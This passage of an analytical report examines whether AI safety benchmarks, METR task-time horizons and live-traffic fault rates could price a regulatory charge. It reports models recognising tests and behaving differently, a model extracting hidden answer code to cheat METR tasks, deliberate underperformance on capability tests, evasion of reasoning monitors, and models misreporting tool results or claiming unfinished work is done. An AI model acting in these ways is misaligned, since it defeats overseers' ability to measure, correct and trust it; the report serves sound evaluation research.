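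The version with three abilities predicted the hidden answers better than the best version with one. Log-loss, an error measure where lower is better, fell from 0.322 to 0.258. This means the typical probability that the predictions gave to the actual outcome rose from about 72% to 77%.

Copyright seems to account for much of the difference. The ability to refuse direct requests had a correlation of 0.785 with the ability to refuse requests inside a scenario, but copyright had correlations of only 0.451 and 0.603 with those two. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorized the text in training. When they removed the copyright prompts, splitting the remaining ability in two lowered log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278, which raises the typical probability assigned to the observed outcome from roughly 75% to 76%. The evidence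 against treating the other prompts as one trait is therefore much weaker than the strong evidence against combining them with copyright.

The second test compared OpenAI and Anthropic models. If HarmBench measures one trait, models from the two developers with the same overall ability to refuse should have the same chance of passing any given prompt. Their chances differed on 13 of the 398 prompts, but on only one when the researchers matched models separately on the three abilities.

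This seems to confirm that the single score was mixing different things, but Stewart and colleagues caution that the narrower matching could also hide real differences between developers. They had only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic ones, and models from the same company are not independent. Their results also apply only to HELM's way of grading HarmBench.

The mix of prompts in a benchmark would matter a great deal for a charge aimed at catastrophic risk. HarmBench has 100 prompts on copyright and 56 on chemical or biological harm. A developer would save as much by fixing 50 copyright failures as by fixing 50 chemical or biological ones. If blocking copyrighted text were easier, developers would have a financial incentive to do that first, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of partly measured work predicts.

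### Whether benchmarks agree with each other

Benchmarks that measure the same concept should rank models similarly. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this on 56 benchmarks, 39 of safety and 17 of capability. They ran 53 models on the benchmarks, which they grouped by the concept each was meant to measure, such as reasoning, refusal or bias. After dropping eight benchmarks because of saturation or formatting problems, they checked how closely the model rankings agreed.

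Capability benchmarks that measured the same concept agreed fairly consistently, but safety benchmarks often didn't. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. Two refusal benchmarks could therefore rank the same developers quite differently, and a regulator would have to pick one.

The way benchmarks collected and graded answers predicted their agreement with each other better than their subjects did. Benchmarks that used a language model to grade answers tended to agree with each other, whatever they were meant to measure. When Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks that used such a grader only with benchmarks that did not, a shared subject no longer predicted any extra agreement.

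Well-made benchmarks may still agree only weakly, because safety may consist of many separate things and two tests of "bias" may each measure a different one well. Desai and colleagues make this point themselves. It is a good defence of the benchmarks as research tools, but it makes a single charge on "safety" harder to justify.

Models can also over-refuse, which means turning down harmless requests. The models that did best on refusal tended to do worst on over-refusal. A charge based only on refusal would reward a developer for making its model refuse almost everything. The regulator could include harmless prompts, as XSTest does, but it would then have to decide how many unnecessary refusals are as bad as one dangerous answer.

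### Safety scores that rise with capability

In 2024, Ren and colleagues found that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks closely followed a general capability score. A developer could therefore appear to make its models safer just by making them more capable.

The 2026 results support the 2024 finding for some kinds of benchmark. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks of the same kind. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was negative. Refusal and over-refusal scores were distinct from capability, so the 2024 finding doesn't apply to every safety score.

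The bias benchmark BBQ makes up a fifth of the HELM average. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the text. A model may answer "John" because it has absorbed a stereotype or because it reasons poorly. Across the 53 models, accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks.

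A charge on BBQ failures would therefore tend to fall as models got better at reasoning, while a charge on training compute would tend to rise. Better reasoning may really make a model's answers less biased, but it may also make the model more useful to someone planning an attack, which the BBQ score does not measure.

### One prompt at a time

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 143 (68%) used isolated exchanges of one prompt and one answer. People use chatbots in longer conversations, where a series of harmless-looking questions can add up to a dangerous one, and AI agents may take hundreds of steps. So a model can refuse every request in a single-turn test and still behave unsafely later in a conversation.

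The review also found that 79% of the benchmarks relied mainly on pass-or-fail scoring, which counts a rude answer and working instructions for a weapon as one failure each. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. The researchers sorted the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as indicative, but small errors would hardly change the overall pattern.

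### When the model can tell it is a test

**Evaluation awareness** is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It can cause a different kind of error from the ones above, because the model can respond to being measured. A boiler does not burn differently when a laboratory measures its emissions. A carmaker's engineers can prepare its cars for a known test cycle, but they have to do so deliberately. A language model might behave differently in tests even if nobody at the company intended it to.

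Suppose developer A's model fails on 2% of harmful requests when it takes them for a test and on 20% when it doesn't. It recognizes 90% of benchmark prompts as tests, and it mistakes 10% of real requests for tests. Developer B's model fails on 10% of harmful requests in either setting. The developers have equal output and pay $1 million per percentage point before the refund:

| Where the regulator measures | A's failures | B's failures | Developer A | Developer B |
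|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the benchmark | 3.8% | 10% | receives $3.1 million | pays $3.1 million |
| In real use | 18.2% | 10% | pays $4.1 million | receives $4.1 million |

A hundred times as many prompts would only give a more precise estimate of 3.8%.

Models can recognize many tests when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of records from tests and from real use and asked which was which. The models rated a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

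These figures depend partly on where the real records come from. The AI model that wrote the answers in them accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings, so some of the apparent skill may be recognition of a writing style. Li and colleagues also treat their result as an upper bound, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted. They didn't measure whether the models behaved differently in tests.

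Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied 37 smaller models that anyone can download. Of these, 24 did better than chance at telling tests from real use, but the best reached only 71% on the same measure, against 82% for people. Training to follow instructions made more difference than size. The best score fell to 62% on material where a test could look like a casual chat and a real request could look like a test, which suggests that much of what looked like awareness was sensitivity to format.

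Nayan and colleagues then compared six measures related to awareness, including how well a model sorted the records, how clearly its internal activity separated tests from real use, and how easily rewording changed its judgement. Only one of the 15 pairs of measures had a statistically significant correlation. The models best at spotting tests changed their answers to harmful requests the least when the framing changed. The researchers conclude that evaluation awareness consists of at least three weakly related traits. A regulator therefore couldn't adjust a model's safety score using a single measurement of "awareness".

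It is less clear whether awareness of being tested makes models look safer than they are. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models the same HarmBench requests with different statements about the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. This fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, but it fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt said that the situation was real. Of 140 comparisons between a model's original answers and its answers under another framing, 21 showed a significant change. A cruder grader that searched the same answers for key words found only one.

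Those experiments changed the wording of the prompt, so they don't show what a model does when it detects a test by itself. The researchers tested this more directly in one small Llama model by altering its internal signal for "test" or "real use". This changed the share of harmful requests it complied with by up to 7.5 percentage points, while random alterations had no such effect. The model became safer when they shifted the signal towards "real use" and less safe when they shifted it towards "test". Nayan and colleagues describe benchmark scores as optimistic upper bounds on safety, but this result suggests that a benchmark could understate this model's safety.

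Other evidence is also mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites some studies in which models that mentioned being in a test tended to behave more safely, and others in which adding or removing such remarks made little difference. The effect probably varies in size and direction between models. This complicates a refunded charge, which can tolerate an error only if all firms share it.

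Developers often check for test awareness by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. Donnelly and colleagues point out that this gives only a lower bound. The UK's AI Security Institute found that one Claude model recognized tests much more often than its predecessor when asked afterwards, but mentioned them much less often without being asked. The researchers also trained a model to mark its answers when it recognized a test, so that they could check other detection methods against the marks. They tried several ways of detecting that recognition from the model's internal activity, but none worked reliably.

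### Better tests and secret tests

Several of these faults belong to today's benchmarks, and better ones would fix them. Test designers could use longer conversations, give severe harms more weight and explain why, and report results on copyright separately from those on weapons. Yu and colleagues recommend similar improvements. They also recommend recording the exact version of every model, prompt and grader so that others can repeat the test, which would be essential if a bill were disputed.

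Harder prompts would also help with saturation, at least for a while. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an analysis that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. A regulator would probably have to replace its test regularly, but a refunded charge could still work because it only compares scores from the same year.

Keeping the prompts secret would stop developers from training their models on the answers, whether deliberately or because the test had appeared online. But testers usually have to send prompts to a commercial model on its developer's computers, where the developer could record them. The regulator would need strict rules about those records or new prompts for each round of testing.

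Secrecy also makes a bill harder to challenge. Stanford CRFM criticized the UK institute for publishing results on five models without naming them, because outsiders couldn't interpret or confirm the findings. An independent laboratory could hold the prompts and check the scores, as accredited laboratories check Swedish boilers, but a developer with millions of dollars at stake would still want to see the questions its model failed.

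Models may recognize a test even if its prompts have been kept secret. Many models in Nayan and colleagues' study relied on format to identify tests, so writing new prompts in the old style would do little to prevent this. Prompts taken from real conversations would be harder to recognize, but they raise problems of privacy and sampling.

### Benchmark scores against the five conditions

A benchmark produces a single number, but only after someone has chosen the tests, weights and graders. A narrower score, such as the failure rate on requests for help with biological weapons, would need fewer of these choices but leave out most other hazards. A perfect score also doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If a model passes all 100 prompts in a test, and those prompts are a random sample of real requests, its actual failure rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). At that rate,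 a million such requests a year would produce 30,000 harmful answers.

Scores are not **additive**, because they don't reflect how much people use a model. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark of how chatbots respond to teenagers in a mental-health crisis. In one category, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. But the researchers estimated that OpenAI's chatbot reached 59% of the relevant teenage users and Anthropic's 3%, and that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5. These figures are rough and rely on proxies, but charging the same amount for both models would clearly be wrong.

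Multiplying each failure rate by the number of relevant requests would give a number of failures that a regulator could add up. For an older Claude model, Yu and colleagues multiplied a 2.2% failure rate on self-harm by the estimated share of real requests that concern it, 5 in 10,000, which gives about one failure per 90,000 requests. For hateful content, a failure rate of 4.9% and a prevalence of 14 in 10,000 give about one per 15,000. The failure rate for hateful content is therefore about twice that for self-harm, but failures across all requests are about six times as frequent. The calculation assumes that models fail as often on real requests as on test prompts, and it needs a count of real requests, which no benchmark supplies.

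Benchmarks are not **continuously metered**. A regulator could run an automated test every day, which would catch a developer that weakened its safeguards after release, but the test would still sample the model's answers to the regulator's questions rather than its answers to users.

Secret prompts would make it harder to fake a score by memorizing answers. They would help less if a model recognizes tests, or if a developer trains its model on the kinds of request that tests usually contain and neglects the rest. An audit of the developer's records might find nothing wrong in either case, because no one would need to tamper with the test or report a false score.

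**Validity** is the hardest condition for benchmark scores to meet. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm to users, since nobody has established how the two are related. To establish this, researchers would have to compare models' scores with how the same models later behaved in real use, since better prompts alone wouldn't be enough. A charge priced per percentage point would need the relationship to be roughly proportional.

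## The length of task a model can complete

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, reports its best-known results in minutes and hours of skilled human work. A model's **time horizon** is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. Human working time is the most natural unit of any AI metric, and a regulator could use it to charge for dangerous capability, because a model that can complete longer tasks could give a criminal hacker more help, or do more damage by itself if its developer lost control of it.

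### From human minutes to a horizon

METR uses tasks that a computer can score as passed or failed, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to do each task, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically try each task. METR uses an expert's estimate for the 29% of its 228 tasks that have no valid measured time.

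The model then tries every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its success rates against the logarithm of task length. If t is the length of a task, h the model's horizon and β the steepness of the curve, the predicted chance of success is

**p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)**

A model has a 50% chance of completing a task whose length t equals its horizon h. With a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, it has an 80% chance on a task of about 71 minutes and a 30% chance on one of 48 hours. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

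A regulator would have to choose the probability at which to measure the horizon. Suppose a second model has a horizon of only 8 hours at 50%, but a steeper curve, with a β of 1. Its horizon at 80% is two hours, compared with the first model's 71 minutes. Its developer would pay less than the first developer under a charge based on the 50% horizon and more under one based on the 80% horizon.

### Whether every hour counts the same

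Hours have a true zero, so 16 hours is twice as long as eight. But a charge on capability needs equal steps in hours to represent equal steps in capability, and Nguyen and Fithian show that this is doubtful. They re-analysed METR's results for 26 models with a method that lets difficulty rise unevenly with the time a task takes humans. Longer tasks were generally harder for AI, but difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

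If horizons grow exponentially, a fixed price per hour also makes the leader's net charge grow exponentially, even when its lead in months stays the same. Suppose two developers with equal output have models with horizons of 16 and 8 hours, and both horizons double every four months, so the second developer stays four months behind. At $1 million per hour, the leader pays a net $4 million. A year later the horizons are 128 and 64 hours, and the leader pays a net $32 million.

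Charging per doubling would keep the payment steady, but the scale would have no true zero. A one-hour horizon is zero doublings above an hour but 5.9 above a minute. At $1 million per doubling, if the two developers held three-quarters and a quarter of output, switching the starting point from an hour to a minute would move about $3 million from the small developer to the large one.

A model also has different horizons for different kinds of task, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. An update in November 2026 included work that requires judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A regulator worried about cyberattacks would want a horizon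 for hacking, and one worried about biological weapons would need a suite of tasks that METR does not have.

### The shortage of long tasks

Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. In May 2026 it reported a length of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. At $1 million per hour, that interval corresponds to a charge of $8.5 million to $55 million.

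The lengths of the long tasks are also the least certain. When METR (2026) introduced this suite in *Time Horizon 1.1*, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR later estimated that 80% of the experts' guesses fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours might take only four.

More long tasks would help, and METR has since added some. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new results for public models. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

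At that pace, the new tasks will also soon be too short, and timing people on longer ones takes a lot of work. Four attempts at each of 20 forty-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person.

### When a model cheats on the test

Models sometimes pass a task by exploiting a fault in the test. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, but it also published what happens under two other rules. The last column below assumes a rival with equal output and a 16-hour horizon, at $1 million per hour:

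| Treatment of cheating | Horizon | Charge before refund | Net result for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | $11.3 million | receives about $2.4 million |
| METR discards the run | 71 hours | $71 million | pays $27.5 million |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | over $270 million | pays over $127 million |

The scoring rule alone changes the charge about 24-fold. The uncertainty within each row is also large. The 95% interval is 5 to 40 hours for the first row and 13 to 11,400 hours for the second. METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

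None of the rules is obviously right for a charge. If cheating counts as failure, a developer whose model cheats pays less, even though a regulator would want to discourage a tendency to cheat. If it counts as success, the developer pays for work the model didn't do, although finding a way around a test is also a worrying capability. Discarding the runs with cheating left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

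METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This is a sensible way to assess a model, but OpenAI could hardly be expected to accept a charge based on it.

### Revised readings and old bills

Until March 2026, METR's calculation mistakenly penalized steep curves, which made every fitted curve too shallow. For the strongest models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task, so their horizons came out too long, while weak models' horizons tended to come out too short. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models.

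Suppose a regulator had billed two developers with equal output at $1 million per hour of horizon, using horizons of 15 and 5 hours, and the correction then reduced the first to 12 hours and left the second unchanged. The first developer had paid a net $5 million but should have paid $3.5 million. The second would have to return $1.5 million, though the error was not its fault. As with the Swedish instruments, an error that affected both equally would have done less damage.

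Sweden sets money aside for corrections and can reopen a year's bill for six years. A regulator using time horizons could do the same when the error is in the calculation, because it would only have to fit the curve again. Corrections would be harder if the tasks had changed. When METR moved to its present suite, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. Developers would have to keep old models working for as long as anyone could dispute a bill.

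A horizon estimate leaves plenty to dispute even if it contains no mistake. METR found that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%. It also recalculated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it really did. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, and without them it drops to 50% at a shorter task length. A developer that fixed its model's careless errors could therefore save $3 million in charges before the refund, even though the model had become more capable.

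### Two eight-hour models

The charge formula adds up every firm's reading, but horizons can't be added in this way. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each do one. It reserves long horizons for work that can't easily be split, such as debugging a system in which every repair exposes another fault. Two models with eight-hour horizons could do twice as many eight-hour tasks as one, but together they would not have a 16-hour horizon.

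A second model provides a second attempt at a longer task, but the benefit is limited because failures tend to repeat. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

A developer usually has several models, so the regulator would also have to decide how to count them. If it added their horizons, a company with a 16-hour model would pay another $1 million for releasing a small one-hour model. If it counted only the longest horizon, the company could release ten more 16-hour models at no extra charge. Neither method reflects how much people use the models, because a model's horizon is the same whether it has ten users or ten million.

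**Continuous metering** matters less here than it did for boilers, because a version of a model doesn't change from hour to hour. A regulator could test each new version and retest it when better tools came out. METR needs at least one to two weeks per evaluation and doesn't cover every notable release, so someone would have to pay for much more testing than happens now.

### Failing on purpose

Developers normally want high scores on capability tests, but a charge would give them a reason to want low ones. They could train a model to fail long tasks that look like METR's, or supply the tester with poor tools. Failing a few tasks might be enough. When METR left out the 34 tasks with public descriptions, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a group of five tasks. If the developer trained the model to fail those five, its horizon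 would presumably fall at least as much, which would reduce the charge by nearly $5 million before the refund.

METR already checks whether models underperform deliberately. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR judged this unlikely for GPT-5 by having an AI review the model's written reasoning and by asking OpenAI to complete a checklist. Both methods depend on the developer's cooperation, and reviewing the reasoning may be becoming less reliable. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more evaluation awareness than its predecessor and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning.

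A company can't easily advertise a model that does a week's work while showing the regulator one that manages two hours, and the regulator could test the model through an ordinary customer account. Neither check would work for a model that the company uses only internally.

### Capability with and without safeguards

The best argument for charging on capability is that a weak model can't do much harm however badly it behaves. METR thinks the risk of catastrophic loss of control from current models is limited more by their capability than by their alignment, which is whether a model's aims match its developer's intentions. It expects alignment to matter more as models improve.

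But the horizon doesn't change when a developer adds safeguards. Evaluators often remove them to find out what a model could do if someone got around them. The UK's AI Security Institute removed them for a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The public versions of the model have guardrails against cyberattacks.

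Suppose two developers have equal output and models with 16-hour task horizons, but one spends $20 million a year on screening out hackers and the other spends nothing. Under a refunded charge on horizons, each would get back what it paid, so the first would get no reward for its screening. A developer could lower its charge only by offering a less capable model, or one that tests as less capable. The horizon's poor validity as a measure of risk is therefore a bigger obstacle than the shortage of long tasks, which money could fix.

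The readings also don't transfer directly to real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks and 35% of its four-to-eight-hour ones. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and that estimates based on METR's scale are 33 to 41 times too long. Part of this gap arises because METR's testers are new to each task and take longer than employees who know the project, as METR acknowledges. The rest is probably because real work is messier than the tests, and a regulator doesn't know which of the two a cyberattack resembles more.

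### A line instead of a price

A threshold requires much less precision than a price, and METR already uses time horizons roughly as thresholds. It estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and cited that range in judging the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessor.

If a law had imposed duties on models with horizons above four hours, it would have covered GPT-5.6 Sol under all three ways of scoring its cheating. With a threshold of 40 hours, coverage would have depended on the scoring method, so a regulator should set thresholds at lengths where the suite has plenty of tasks. The regulator could use training compute to decide which models to test and the horizon to decide which duties apply. Those duties could include the safeguards that a charge on horizons would not reward.

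Developers near the line would still have a reason to make their models underperform. A regulator could make an imprecise result less useful to developers by applying the duties whenever the upper end of the interval crosses the line. Under this rule, a four-hour line would have covered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because its interval reached nearly six hours. OpenAI would have had a reason to help METR narrow the interval, much as Sweden's high default gives plants a reason to buy a measuring instrument.

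## Rates of bad behaviour in live use

A company that runs a chatbot can take a random sample of **live traffic**, the real conversations and agent runs that its deployed model handles, and count how often the model does something it shouldn't. Of all AI measures, this is the closest to the instrument in a boiler's flue. Sampling can go on all year and cover the answers that users receive, much as Swedish plants sample their gas after the cleaning equipment. A developer could lower its reading by screening out dangerous answers, which it could not do under a charge on compute or time horizons.

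### From conversations to a rate

Some faults occur only a few times in 100,000 answers, and people can't read enough conversations to count them. Developers instead use a language model as a grader. They give it a written definition of one kind of fault and a conversation that ends with the answer to be graded, and the grader flags the answer if it fits the definition. If it flags 63 answers out of 100,000, the rate is 0.063%.

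Sampling error, as a percentage of the rate, is larger for rarer faults. At a rate of 63 flagged answers per 100,000, a sample of 700,000 contains about 440 of them, and the margin of error is about 9% either way. At 4 per 100,000, the sample contains 28, and the margin is about 37%.

Multiplying the rate by the number of answers gives a count of bad answers that can go into the charge formula. Suppose developer A's models give 10 billion answers a year, with 60 bad answers per 100,000, and developer B's give 2 billion, with 120 per 100,000. At $10 per bad answer, A pays in $60 million and B $24 million. If the agency refunds the money in proportion to the number of answers, A gets back $70 million and B $14 million. B therefore pays A a net $10 million, although A's models gave more bad answers in total. However, developers could inflate the number of answers as easily as the number of tokens,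 for example by having a model ask a needless question before each answer.

The measured rate also depends on how good the grader is. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had three OpenAI models score the severity of faults from 0 to 7. GPT-5 agreed most closely with human experts, followed by the older o3 and then o1.

Even a good grader can miss a fault that shows up only later. One user in Sheahan's study asked for code to delete some data from a spreadsheet, and the model's code deleted entire rows. The grader could tell this was wrong because the user came back to complain. Sheahan's graders looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, which were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. This is a good way to find new kinds of fault, but a sample of such conversations would overstate how common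 those faults are.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Rates of bad behaviour in live use can only be measured after a model is released. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at OpenAI to predict them. The researchers took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message and had the new model write the next answer. A grader then counted the faults. After the new model's release, they ran the same grader on its real conversations and compared the rates.

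They used about 1.3 million conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, held between August 2025 and March 2026. The grader looked for 20 kinds of fault. Eleven concern content:

- harassment, hate, extremism and graphic violence
- sexual content, and sexual content involving minors
- help with violent crime, with other crime and with self-harm
- reinforcing delusions and encouraging emotional dependence

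The other nine concern the model's own conduct:

- inventing facts, hiding uncertainty and misreporting what a tool returned
- claiming to have finished a task when it hasn't, to be working in the background or to have had experiences in the physical world
- asking for needless confirmation
- remarking in its reasoning that it is being tested
- "calculator hacking", which means using the web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had done a search

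Here are the rates for half of them, per 100,000 answers:

| Fault | GPT-5.2 in live use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming unfinished work is done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Misreporting tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
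| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The rate of misreported tool results tripled, and the replays predicted the increase almost exactly. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. Across all forecasts, the median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). A developer that should pay $10 million could therefore easily get a forecast bill of $6.7 million or $15 million.

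The researchers compared the replays with OpenAI's ordinary tests for disallowed content, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Between one model and the next, 13 of the content rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays predicted the direction correctly for 12 of these, and the ordinary tests for seven. Three of the ordinary tests' six misses were on extremism, where they found no failures in any of the models and so couldn't predict a direction. When small changes were included, the replays' lead narrowed to 20 correct out of 27, against 16 for the ordinary tests.

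A much simpler forecast is that the new model will behave like the last one. For GPT-5.4, the replays did not beat this forecast overall on the score Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance. The replays did better on 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and worse on most of the others.

The researchers registered their forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, but before looking at its live rates, they improved the method and revised the forecasts. They also corrected two errors after looking at the rates, so they don't treat the statistical result favouring the replays over the ordinary tests as confirmed.

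A regulator wouldn't need forecasts for the bill itself, because it could wait for the live readings. It might use replays to check those readings, but replays aren't accurate enough for this yet. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, the rates still differed from the live ones, partly because the replay software differed from the software that serves customers. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

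Live rates also change while the model stays the same. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week while one model was on the market than from one model to the next. Updates to the chatbot's instructions may explain some of this, and changes in what people ask may explain more. A charge based on one month's sample could therefore be badly wrong for the year.

### Whether the model notices

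Replays largely avoid evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records into tests and real use. It classified about 5.4% of real conversations and about 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, but did the same for at least 98.9% of the records from every ordinary test. Many of its mistakes on real conversations involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

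The researchers also checked how often the model's written reasoning discussed how someone would grade or oversee it. This happened in 0.12% of real conversations, but in 62% to 76% of runs that tested whether the model would scheme or cheat.

Measuring behaviour in live use leaves no separate test for the model to detect. A model might still behave well only because it predicts that someone is reading. This doesn't distort the measure if the regulator samples from all traffic, because the good behaviour is real. It becomes a problem if the model can identify the conversations that nobody reads.

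Agent runs are harder to replay than chats, because an agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and websites. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. The researchers instead had another language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees. At first, a model asked to pick out the real run chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. Once the imitator had a copy of the code and records of earlier tool calls, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

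### A check with public conversations

Outsiders can't repeat this work because the conversations are private. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same approach with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to a chatbot and agreed to have their chats released with identifying details removed. The researchers replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the results with the rates in live use.

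The public conversations were somewhat predictive. In Williams and colleagues' version of the comparison, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The replays correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64% of the time. But Sheahan and Carroll's range for 95% of the predictions extends to a factor of 11 in each direction. Within that range, a developer that should pay $10 million could get a bill for anywhere from $0.9 million to $110 million.

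The predictions were worst for the faults most connected with agents, such as misreporting tool results or claiming that unfinished work is done, with errors about 37 times as large as for the other categories. WildChat has few agentic conversations. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. Withholding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for behavioural faults only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, although errors for hidden uncertainty roughly tripled.

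An advantage of a public collection over live readings is that every developer's model can answer the same requests, whereas live rates also depend on the users. Suppose two companies sell the same model, which fails on 10% of harmful requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful at the first company and one in 10,000 at the second, their live rates are 10 and 1 failures per 100,000 requests. A charge on harm should perhaps reflect this difference, but it would also let the first company lower its bill by driving its worst users to a competitor.

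Sheahan and Carroll compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. Because companies differ on what content is acceptable, they had to drop OpenAI's categories and instead asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything it considered misaligned. They acknowledge that an OpenAI grader may favour OpenAI models. The ranking hardly changed when they used o3 as the grader, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

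### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A grader makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some faults, and it flags some harmless answers. If p is the true rate of faults, d the share of faults that the grader detects and f the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake, then the flagged rate is p × d + (1 − p) × f. Solving for p gives

**true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)**

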